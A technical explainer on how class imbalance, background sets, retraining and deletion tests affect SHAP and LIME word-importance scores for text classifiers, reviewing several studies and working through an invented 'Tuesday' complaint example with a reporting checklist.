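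In a logistic regression whose only inputs are which words are present, the class mix can change the size of a word's average exact SHAP score but not its sign, because adding a word with a positive coefficient raises the output whatever else the text contains. If a word's average changes sign between two test sets, and sampling error is too small to explain it, the word's effect on the classifier's output probably depends on the other words in the text.

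A word's average importance is also noisier in the minority class because it is computed from fewer texts. If the word's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class, the standard error of the average is 0.016 for 10 positive texts and 0.005 for 90 negative ones.

### Grouping by true or predicted class

"Positive texts" can mean texts that really are positive or texts that the classifier calls positive. This breakdown of the 100 texts from the example above shows the difference:

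| | Classifier predicts positive | Classifier predicts negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really positive | 8 texts, +0.25 | 2 texts, 0.00 | 10 texts, +0.20 |
| Really negative | 10 texts, +0.18 | 80 texts, −0.135 | 90 texts, −0.10 |
| All | 18 texts, +0.21 | 82 texts, −0.13 | 100 texts, −0.07 |

Grouping texts by true class shows how a word affects the classifier's output on texts of each class, but it requires correct labels. Grouping by predicted class shows what the word contributed when the classifier predicted a given class, and it works on unlabelled texts. However, it is partly circular, because texts end up in the "positive" group when their words push the output towards "positive".

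Grouping texts by true class or by predicted class can hide errors. Ten of the negative texts were wrongly classified as positive, and the word pushed them towards that wrong answer by 0.18 on average. Grouping by true class combines them with the correctly classified negative texts, for an average of −0.10, and grouping by predicted class mixes them with the correct positive predictions. Someone looking for the causes of errors needs all four cells of the table. The word lists for Swedish political parties in the previous section used only correctly classified speeches, which leaves out the errors.

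Predicted classes also depend on the threshold. When positive texts are rare, people often lower the threshold below 0.5 to catch more of them. This moves some texts from the "negative" group to the "positive" one and changes both averages, even though the probabilities and attributions stay the same.

### Unbalanced background sets

In SHAP variants that use a background set, the class mix can also change the individual scores before anyone averages them. Suppose a model outputs 0.1 for every negative text in the background set and 0.9 for every positive one. With 90% negative texts, the base value is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With equal numbers, it is 0.50. Since the attributions must add up to the output minus the base value, the total for each text changes too:

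| Output for the text | Total of its scores, 90/10 background | Total of its scores, balanced background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.32 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.72 | +0.40 |

For a text with an output of 0.5, the explanation of the prediction depends on the background set. With the 90/10 set, the words together raise the output well above average, but with the balanced set they have no net effect. Individual words can still have nonzero scores when the total is 0, because positive and negative scores can cancel out.

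The score of an individual word can also change sign. For example, a word in a linear model might have a coefficient of +1 and an average TF-IDF value of 0.14 in positive texts and 0.02 in negative texts. Its background mean is then 0.032 with the 90/10 set and 0.08 with the balanced set. If its value in the text being explained is 0.06, its score is +0.028 with the 90/10 set and −0.020 with the balanced set.

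In a linear model, this change of 0.048 is the same for every text, so the background set does not affect the difference between the word's average scores in positive and negative texts. Comparing the same word across classes is therefore safer than comparing different words within a text, because the scores of different words may shift by different amounts.

A random background set can also have a different class mix from the data. If 10% of the texts are positive, a random set of 100 will usually contain between 4 and 16 positive ones, which puts the base value between 0.13 and 0.23. Drawing exactly 10 positive and 90 negative texts removes this variation and keeps the data's class mix.

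None of this applies when SHAP masks tokens or LIME deletes words, because neither uses a background set. Both methods' average importances still depend on which texts contain the word.

### The BalanceSHAP study

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) used records of 44,918 intensive care patients, 8.8% of whom died, to test the effect of balancing. They used a small neural network to predict death from 21 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, and explained its predictions with Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

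They balanced two sets of patients separately while keeping the network fixed. Deaths made up either 8.8% or 50% of the background set. The set to explain was either the full 8,982 patients or a reduced set of 1,579 with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. They chose the survivors for the reduced set by grouping survivors into three clusters of similar patients and drawing the same number from each. They released the procedure as the Python library BalanceSHAP.

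In the first evaluation, Liu and colleagues plotted each variable's SHAP scores against its values. With the unbalanced background set, they marked 14 points that broke the trend, such as a patient whose score for age did not fit the pattern of risk rising with age. After they balanced the background set, only three of these points still broke the trend, and balancing the patients being explained corrected two of those. They regard the remaining point, a patient with an unusually high chloride level, as a genuine outlier.

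This is weak evidence that the balanced scores are more accurate. A neural network can combine variables, so a score that breaks the trend may correctly describe how the network used that patient's data. Judging scores by how well they follow a trend favours the smoother explanation, even if it is less faithful to the network.

In the second evaluation, Liu and colleagues ranked the variables by mean absolute SHAP score, trained new networks on only the top few, and measured the AUC of these networks. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

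| Variables kept | Neither set balanced | Background set balanced | Both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.775 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 11 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.820 |
| 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

Balancing both sets raised the AUC by at most 0.014, and with 12 or more variables it made practically no difference. The AUC also didn't rise steadily as the sets became more balanced. With 20%, 30% or 40% deaths in both sets, the AUC for the top five variables was 0.763, lower than without balancing.

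Liu and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between random background sets with the same share of deaths. The earlier study of background size, which also used intensive care records, found that the ranking of variables can change considerably from one random set to the next. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to which records were drawn rather than to the share of deaths. The test also measures how well a new network can predict death from the top variables, not how much the original network relied on them.

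The reduced set cut the running time from 17 minutes to under 4, but a random sample of 1,579 patients with the original class proportions would presumably have saved about as much time.

Little of this applies to text classifiers explained with mask tokens, because nearly all of the improvement in AUC came from balancing the background set, and these explanations don't use one. Balancing the explained patients as well changed the AUC by 0.005 or less. Both steps are possible for a classifier that takes word counts or TF-IDF values, but the evidence comes from 21 variables with a value for every patient. Most words are missing from most texts, so discarding texts from the majority class can leave very few examples of a word.

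### The credibility-index study

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, asked whether explanations are more stable when the model has learned from balanced data. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. They add random noise of about 3% to each numerical feature, repeat this 20 times for each case and calculate

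CIES = 1 − (average weighted change in the scores) / (weighted size of the original scores)

with negative results set to zero. The weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the original ranking, so changes in the top features count most. For example, suppose two features score 0.30 and 0.10, and noise changes these scores to 0.24 and 0.13. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted change is 0.05 and the weighted size is 0.233, which gives a CIES of 0.79.

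They trained four kinds of tree-based model on three datasets, first on the original data and then after applying SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial cases of the minority class until the classes are equal. The table shows the average CIES of SHAP explanations for 100 test cases, before and after balancing:

| Model | Phone customers who left (26.5% of 7,043) | Bad credit risks (30% of 1,000) | Employees who quit (16.1% of 1,470) |
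|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 → 0.955 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.936 → 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.894 → 0.910 | 0.808 → 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 → 0.821 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 0.936 → 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 → 0.870 | 0.969 → 0.956 | 0.961 → 0.867 |

Balancing the classes reduced stability in nine of the 12 comparisons, with the largest falls in the most unbalanced dataset. But the less stable explanations may describe more useful models. The random forest trained on the original employee data was 83.7% accurate, about the same as always predicting that nobody quits, and its F-score for employees who quit was only 0.17. Balancing raised that F-score to 0.33. A model that rarely predicts the minority class may have stable explanations simply because its output hardly changes.

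Văduva and colleagues checked how closely CIES follows the stability of the predictions. The two shared about half of their variance for random forests, but only 11% to 20% for the other models. So the fall for the random forest may largely reflect a more sensitive model, while the falls for the others probably have other causes as well.

This study gives a reason to check a text classifier's explanations again after retraining it on balanced data, but it doesn't test whether to rebalance a test set. SMOTE changes the training data, so each comparison involves two different models, whereas the sign reversal above happens with a single model. The study also doesn't test text, which Văduva and colleagues leave for future work. Their noise has no direct equivalent in text, since a word can't be 3% more present. The nearest equivalent is rewording, which can change the meaning.

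### Arguments for and against rebalancing

Rebalancing a test set means counting both classes equally, however common each one is. The main argument for it is that the minority class is often the reason the classifier exists. If 2% of messages are threats, a plain average of word importance mostly describes how the classifier treats harmless messages. Rebalancing also makes test sets easier to compare. If the share of complaints rises from 10% to 30% between January and June, a word's plain average can change even if the classifier treats each kind of message as before.

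The argument against rebalancing is that the average no longer describes the texts the classifier processes in use. If 90% of the texts containing the word are negative, the word lowers the output by 0.07 on average, and reporting the rebalanced value of +0.05 would mislead anyone who wants to know its overall effect. Rebalancing can also hide false alarms. The example above has ten false alarms among 90 negative texts, and a random sample of ten negative texts would include only about one.

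Balancing the classes also doesn't remove other differences between groups of texts or people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared how faithfully explanations reproduce a model's outputs for different groups. The gaps between groups stayed about the same after oversampling increased the minority class's share. The paper also warns that class imbalance could affect how sensitive faithfulness measures are, and recommends choosing a measure to suit the setting where people will use the model.

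Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. A plain average over a representative test set is the right summary of a word's effect in ordinary use. To compare how the classifier treats the two classes, a separate average for each class is better than any single number, including a rebalanced average.

### Class-wise reporting, reweighting and balanced sampling

The table compares the options for the word that occurs in 10 positive and 90 negative texts. The standard errors are calculated assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class and that the number of texts in each class is fixed.

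| Method | Result | Texts used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.07 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Class-wise reporting | +0.20 and −0.10 | 10 and 90 | 0.016 and 0.005 |
| Reweighting to equal shares | +0.05 | 100 | 0.008 |
| Balanced sampling, 10 texts per class | about +0.05 | 20 | 0.011 |

Class-wise reporting loses the least information. Readers can calculate the average for any class mix from the two numbers and see any sign reversal at once. The drawback is longer tables. With three classes, each word needs nine averages, one for the attribution towards each class in texts of each class.

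A class average can still mix different kinds of text. *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* (2023) gives an artificial example with 2,000 cases, in which a neural network learns a simple rule and the explanations cover only the 489 minority-class cases. A case belongs to this class if the first feature is 0 and the second and third are both 1, or if the first is 1 and the fourth and fifth are both 1. In one case where the first feature is 0, the second and third score about +0.29 and +0.30, while the fourth and fifth score +0.04 and −0.07. Because the rule swaps the roles of the two pairs when the first feature is 1, an average over the whole minority class would make all four features look moderately important, although only one pair decides each case.

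Reweighting uses every text and produces a single number. The weights can match any class shares, not just equal ones. If a test set has equal classes but only 2% of the texts the classifier is applied to are positive, weights of 0.02 for the positive class and 0.98 for the negative class would give the example word an average of −0.094, assuming the word is equally common in both classes. This works only if the test texts in each class resemble those the classifier is applied to.

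Anyone who reweights texts should also say whether the weights equalize the classes or the word's occurrences. The word in the first table that occurs in 45% of 100 positive texts and 5% of 900 negative ones already appears in 45 texts of each class, and its average is +0.05. Giving each positive text nine times the weight equalizes the classes, but 90% of the word's weight then comes from positive texts and its average rises to +0.17.

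Balanced sampling usually means discarding majority texts, which is wasteful if the explanations already exist. It can also remove words from the ranking. If a word occurs in five of 900 negative texts and in no positive ones, a random selection of 100 negative texts will miss it more than half the time. BalanceSHAP draws equally from clusters, which gives unusual majority cases more weight than they have in the data and so can change the majority average.

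Repeating minority texts gives the same average as reweighting but makes the sample look larger than it is. Counting each of the 10 positive texts nine times produces 180 scores and an apparent standard error of 0.004, when the correct value is 0.008.

Balanced sampling makes more sense before running the explainer, when there is only enough computing time to explain some of the texts. Suppose the test set has 100 positive and 900 negative texts, a word occurs in 10% of each class, and there is time for 200 explanations. A random selection would include only about two positive texts with the word, so the standard error of its positive average would be 0.035. Explaining all 100 positive texts and 100 of the negative ones lowers this to 0.016. Giving each negative text nine times the weight of a positive one then recovers the average for the original mix, but its standard error is 0.014, compared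 with 0.011 for a random selection.

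## Telling the model's behaviour from the data's patterns

A word may keep a high average importance even after someone has allowed for rare words and unbalanced classes. The score could still come from any of four sources:

- The explainer's sampling: LIME or SHAP happened to draw perturbed texts that favoured the word.
- The make-up of the test set: the scores are accurate, but the word matters only in the kind of text that this test set happens to contain.
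- A habit of this trained model: the model uses the word, but another training run on the same data could have produced a model that doesn't.
- An association in the training data: the word goes with one class in the training texts, so most models would learn to use it.

Sampling and the test set distort the description of the model, whereas a tendency or learned association is part of the model itself, even if the model learned it from very little evidence. If a classifier has learned from three complaints to treat "zebra" as a sign of a complaint, a faithful explanation should give the word a high score. The association is spurious, but it will affect the next message that mentions a zebra, so dropping "zebra" from the list as noise hides a fault in the classifier.

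Two different kinds of classifier relied on the header words in the 20 Newsgroups posts, so they had learned an association between those words and the class labels. Such an association can still fail on other data, as this one did on the outside web pages.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Bastings and colleagues (2021) explain in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* why it is a mistake to trust an explanation because it highlights the words you would have chosen, as people tend to do. Earlier research found that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". An explanation that highlighted "dull" and "wooden" in such a review would look sensible but be wrong, because the classifier relied mainly on the rating. A reader might take the correct explanation, which would highlight "3" and "10", for an error.

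Agreement between two explanation methods isn't strong evidence either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of short film reviews. It compares attributions for the model's internal features (patterns of activity that a second network extracts) with the measured effect of changing those features directly. The attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but agreed poorly with the measured effects. The attributions were for internal features rather than words, but LIME and SHAP could fail in a similar way, because both run the classifier on texts with missing words and so can share an error.

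Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that two methods often compute different quantities, so their results need not agree. They suggest counting a difference as a real disagreement only if both methods explain the same output for the same units and treat missing features in the same way, and if a larger sampling budget doesn't remove the difference.

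### Planted words

The most direct way to test faithfulness is to train a classifier on words that researchers have planted, so that they know the right answer. Bastings and colleagues did this with single sentences from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and set the labels by one of three rules:

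- Single token: one invented token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a further invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both tokens, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that a lone token didn't mark a text as artificial.

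Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on test sets in which every text had a planted shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

The table shows LIME's precision for BERT as the number of perturbed texts rises from 100 to 3,000. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two otherwise.

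| Texts | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Full reviews | 0.91 → 0.99 | 0.62 → 0.77 | 0.44 → 0.71 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.67 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.78 |

LIME is good at finding a single decisive word but often misses one word of a pair. A precision of 0.59 means that, on average, about 1.2 of its top two tokens were planted. Sampling error probably explains little of the remaining error, because precision improved almost no further after 1,000 perturbed texts. For ordered pairs in full reviews, it was 0.70 with 1,000 texts and 0.71 with 3,000.

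The results also depended on what replaced the missing tokens. These figures are for BERT's token for unknown words. Its mask token did worse in almost every configuration, and deletion did worse on average than either. For the token-in-context rule on single sentences, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Like Kim and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues attribute the mask token's worse results to its absence from the classifier's own training data, where the unknown-word token did appear.

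An explanation method that works for one kind of model may fail for another. One method scores each token by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding. For BERT, it found the planted tokens with a precision of 0.87 to 1.00. For an LSTM, an older type of neural network, its precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine combinations of dataset and rule.

The experiment doesn't include SHAP, and each result comes from one trained model and one run. The planted tokens also determine the label perfectly. A real spurious word usually only makes a label more likely, so LIME may find it less reliably.

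The GPT-2 study used a similar test on pairs of texts that differed by one known change. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means chance. Attributions detected sentiment added to a text fairly well (0.792) but hardly detected sentiment removed from one (0.520). If word scores behave the same way, they may show the effect of a word that is present better than the effect of one that is absent.

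### Models that differ only in their starting weights

Behaviour specific to one trained model should disappear, or at least change, after retraining. Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested how much explanations differ between retrained models. They used four datasets (financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and short biographies), each with four pretrained networks, for 16 combinations.

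In each case they trained two classifiers, which differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pretrained network and made the same prediction for the vast majority of texts. They also made an "untrained" version of the first by replacing the weights in those layers with random ones, then compared the top 25% of tokens in each explanation using the Jaccard index, scaled from 0 to 100.

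| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |

Two random selections would score about 14. Two lists that score 65 share about 79% of their tokens, and two that score 29 share about 45%. KernelSHAP's explanations therefore depend heavily on what the top layers learned, while the plain gradient's explanations hardly depend on it. The one exception for KernelSHAP was RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the overlap was 50 between the trained classifiers and 85 with the untrained one.

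The gradient result is surprising because essentially the same method found the planted tokens in BERT almost perfectly. One possible reason is that the "untrained" classifiers keep the pretrained network's weights below the top layers. The gradient passes through that network, so its ranking may reflect information stored there. Randomizing every layer would be a stricter test.

About a fifth of KernelSHAP's top tokens differed between two classifiers that made nearly the same predictions. Some of this difference must be sampling error, because KernelSHAP drew a new sample for each classifier. Rerunning it on one of the classifiers would show how much, since the top tokens for two different models are unlikely to overlap more than those from two runs on the same model.

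A follow-up, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), added such reruns and found that SHAP scores for whole sentences varied less between runs than scores for tokens. Sentence scores also distinguished trained from untrained classifiers more clearly. For BERT on film reviews, the top 25% of sentences in the two explanations did not overlap in almost half the cases. That is about what one would expect if the explanations were unrelated, because two random pairs of sentences from an eight-sentence review have no sentence in common 54% of the time.

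People labelled texts more accurately when shown highlighted sentences than when shown highlighted tokens. This measures whether highlights help people find the true label, not whether the classifier used the highlighted passage.

### Whether the scores recover effects in the data

Many researchers use SHAP and LIME to learn about the world rather than about a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mainly in business research, that used either method. Of these, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, such as what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

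To see how often this works, they simulated 81 tabular datasets of 5,000 cases each, using formulas they had written themselves. The datasets varied in the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate model from several types and compared its explanations with the true formula in two ways:

- Direction: when a feature changes slightly, does the explanation imply that the outcome moves the right way?
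- Strength: does the explanation rank the features in the right order of importance?

Both measures were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But on some datasets the results were much worse, with SHAP's measure of strength, a rank correlation, falling as low as about 0.5. LIME's measure of direction also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Higher model accuracy helped explanations match the data's patterns, especially in the direction of SHAP scores, but did not guarantee a match. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first for one model and 11th out of 20 for another. Correlation between features was the main cause of errors, because it lets models predict equally well from different features. This is likely to matter for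 text, where words such as "San" and "Francisco" often occur together.

The true order of importance came from applying SHAP or LIME to the true formula, so the experiment measures errors that arise because the model differs from the formula. It leaves out errors the explainer would make even with a perfect model, such as a score near zero for a word with two opposite effects.

Comparing rankings from equally accurate models helps to show when to trust a ranking, which is the most useful finding for practice. Across datasets, agreement between the models' rankings correlated with how well the ranking matched the true one (0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME). Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging this (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). Agreement between explanations was a much weaker guide to whether the direction of an effect was right (0.33 for SHAP and 0.22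 for LIME).

In these simulations, the labels came from the true formula plus noise, so no dataset contained anything like the newsgroup headers. Models that all learn to rely on headers will agree with one another and still be wrong about which words relate to religion. Agreement across models is good evidence that a score reflects the training data rather than a quirk of one model, but it can't show that the association holds outside that data.

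### Gender cues in recommendation letters

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily claims about a model can be confused with claims about its data. The researchers collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists. They replaced names with placeholders and changed explicitly male words, such as "he" and "father", to their female equivalents. They trained DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2 to predict the applicant's gender from the edited letters.

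Before the male words were changed, DistilBERT was 99.9% accurate. Afterwards the three models were 61% to 63% accurate, which Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance. But 69% of the letters were for men, so always answering "male" would have been more accurate.

The recall for each gender is better evidence of a remaining signal. DistilBERT correctly identified 40% of the letters for women and 74% of those for men, an average of 0.573, whereas always giving the same answer scores 0.5. With about 900 test letters, the standard error is about 0.017, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another possible explanation is that the classifier recognized an applicant's history from another letter. The letters were divided at random between training and test sets, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all the letters for one applicant together.

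To find the words responsible, they averaged SHAP scores over the letters and kept tokens that occurred at least 20 times. "Humanitarian" and "delightful" pointed towards women, and "military" and "humble" towards men. For Llama 2, they averaged over a random sample of only 100 letters. A word that occurs in 20 of the 8,992 letters would probably not appear in that sample.

They then masked the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's average recall fell from 0.573 to 0.560, which is within the margin of error, and RoBERTa's rose from 0.55 to 0.57. Llama 2's average recall fell from 0.563 to exactly 0.500, while its accuracy rose to 69%. A model that answered "male" for every letter would get the same scores.

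This might mean that the masked words carried all the signal Llama 2 had used, or that the newly trained model just predicted the majority answer. Masking an equal number of random words of similar frequency, and repeating the training several times, would help to distinguish these explanations. The study reports no such control, so it doesn't establish that these particular words revealed the applicants' gender.

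Its results for individual words show why a model's behaviour and the data's patterns need separate evidence. Masking "leadership" changed DistilBERT's prediction from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the word strongly contributes to a prediction of "male", but their own word statistics show that it is slightly more typical of letters for women. Of the ten words in the list of prediction changes, four ("leadership", "research", "support" and "rotation") are associated with one gender in the model's predictions and the other in the letters.

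A classifier can use a word in a way that doesn't match its overall frequency, because the surrounding words matter. But the counts are also small, and a split at least as extreme as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The list shows only the words with the largest differences.

The study therefore supports the claim that the letters still contain a weak signal of gender, provided that no applicant's letters fell on both sides of the split. Its word lists are suggestions to test. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on who was accepted, so the study can't show whether the wording affected anyone's chances.

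### Changing one thing at a time

The four sources can be separated by changing one part of the process while keeping the rest fixed. The cheapest steps come first:

1. Explain the same texts again with new random seeds.
2. Explain new test texts that contain the word, keeping the classifier fixed.
3. Retrain the classifier on the same data with new starting weights, preferably about ten times, and explain the same texts with each version.
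4. Retrain it on data in which the word no longer predicts the label.
5. Insert the word into neutral texts and remove it from texts that contain it, and record how the original classifier's output changes.

For step 4, spreading the word evenly over the classes is better than deleting it everywhere, because a classifier that has never seen a word may react to it unpredictably. For step 5, a similar word should serve as a control, because any insertion might change the output.

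| Change | If the effect remains | If the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Sampling error is not the cause. | The score was sampling noise, and the explainer needs more perturbed texts. |
| New test texts | The score applies beyond the original test set. | The average depended on a few texts or on their class mix. |
| Retrained on the same data | Models of this kind generally learn to use the word from this data. | It is a habit of the original model, which still affects that model's predictions. |
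| Word no longer predicts the label in training | The effect comes from elsewhere, such as pretraining, related words or an error of the explainer. | The association in the training data caused it. |
| Word inserted or removed | The word itself changes the output. | The word matters only in certain contexts, or the explainer credited the wrong word. |

Retraining on the same data can't show whether the association was an accident of that sample. Checking this requires training on a fresh sample or counting how often the word appears with each class in new data. People who can only query a classifier through a web service can't retrain it, but they can carry out steps 1, 2 and 5. Those steps are enough to show that the classifier uses a word, but not why.

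### An invented case

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 20,000 messages, half of them complaints. With 5,000 perturbed texts per message, LIME gives "Tuesday" an average score of +0.12 towards "complaint" over the 25 test messages that contain it. The word occurs in 60 training messages, and 54 of them are complaints, because a large delivery failed one Tuesday.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
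| Ten new seeds | Averages vary around +0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.004 |
| 100 later messages with "Tuesday" | +0.09, standard error 0.01 |
| Ten classifiers retrained on the same data | +0.08 on average, from +0.05 to +0.11 |
| Ten classifiers trained with "Tuesday" spread evenly over the classes | +0.01 on average, from −0.01 to +0.03 |
| "On Tuesday" inserted into 200 neutral messages | Output rises by 0.07, against 0.01 for "on Thursday" |

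The new seeds rule out sampling error, since 0.004 is tiny compared with 0.12. The average is 0.03 lower for the later messages, but if scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between messages, the original average has a standard error of 0.02. The difference is then only about 1.3 standard errors. We should also expect a small fall, because "Tuesday" was noticed for its high score in the first test set.

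"Tuesday" shifts the predictions of all ten retrained classifiers in the same direction, so the effect is not peculiar to the original classifier. To break the association between the word and complaints, the company deletes "Tuesday" from 24 complaints and inserts "on Tuesday" into 24 messages that are not complaints. The word now occurs 30 times in each class, and its total count is unchanged. The effect almost vanishes, which shows that the classifiers learned it from the association.

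Of the 100 later messages with "Tuesday", 50 are complaints, the same share as among all messages. The association was an accident of the training period, so the word is spurious, but LIME's high score for it was correct. Retraining on the same data would not help, so the company needs to change the training data.

If the original classifier had given "Tuesday" a high score but the ten retrained ones had scored it near zero, the company could instead use a classifier from another training run or average the predictions of several.

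### The limits of deletion tests

Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the output changes, share the assumptions of LIME and SHAP. Each method tends to do best on a test that removes words the same way it does (see the section on missing words).

In the invented case, deleting "Tuesday" from the 100 later messages might lower the output by 0.09 on average, while replacing it with "Thursday" lowers it by 0.06. The other 0.03 could come from the mention of any weekday, or from the gap that deletion leaves in the sentence. A deletion test counts the whole 0.09 in favour of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite research on image classifiers in which explanations could have appeared faithful because the classifiers performed worse on unnatural inputs.

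Zafar and colleagues replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted class changed. For BERT on single sentences from reviews, this took 22% of the tokens with KernelSHAP's ranking and 61% with a random one. But even on the untrained classifier, KernelSHAP's ranking needed only about half as many tokens as the random one.

Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the explanation method. But a classifier with random top layers still computes something from its input, and a faithful explanation should identify the tokens that affect its output. The result is a better argument against reading too much into deletion tests than against the explanation method. A good score on a deletion test shows that removing the highlighted words changes the output, but not that the classifier learned to use those words from the training data. For this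 reason, Zafar and colleagues recommend reporting the result for an untrained classifier as a baseline.

Replacing a word with a natural alternative or inserting it into a complete sentence avoids some of these problems. But few words fit into most messages as easily as "on Tuesday", and a word may affect the output only next to certain others. A test that inserted the planted tokens one at a time would have missed the effect of those that worked in pairs.

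### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any set of attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to the invented case.

| Item | Report for "Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Complaint classifier; probability of "complaint"; scores averaged over messages |
| 2. Features and display | Whole words; signed mean |
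| 3. Baseline or reference | Words deleted from the message; no background set |
| 4. Treatment of missing features | LIME deletes every occurrence of a word; default bandwidth |
| 5. Sampling design | LIME's random deletions |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores need not add up to the output |
| 7. Budget, seeds and uncertainty | 5,000 perturbed texts; ten seeds; standard deviation of the average 0.004 |
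| 8. Sanity check | Average falls to +0.01 when the word no longer predicts the label in training |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Insertion raises the output by 0.07 (control: 0.01); stable across seeds |
| 10. Known failure modes | Deletion leaves unnatural sentences; one score can hide opposite effects |

Item 8 of the checklist is a check that randomizes the model's weights or the training data. Spreading one word evenly over the classes is a narrower version of this check. A full report would also compare the whole ranking with the one from a classifier with random weights.

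The checklist covers explanations of single predictions, so a report of an average should also give the number of test texts that contain the word, how those texts divide between the classes, whether texts without the word count in the denominator, and how many words were in the ranking the word came from. If the classifier was retrained, the report should give the range of results as well as the mean.

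The wording of the conclusion should match the evidence. Supporting the claim "This classifier treats 'Tuesday' as a sign of a complaint" requires new seeds, new texts and an insertion test. Supporting the claim "Classifiers trained on these messages learn to do so" also requires retraining. "Customers complain more on Tuesdays" is a claim about customers, so testing it requires counting complaints in new data.
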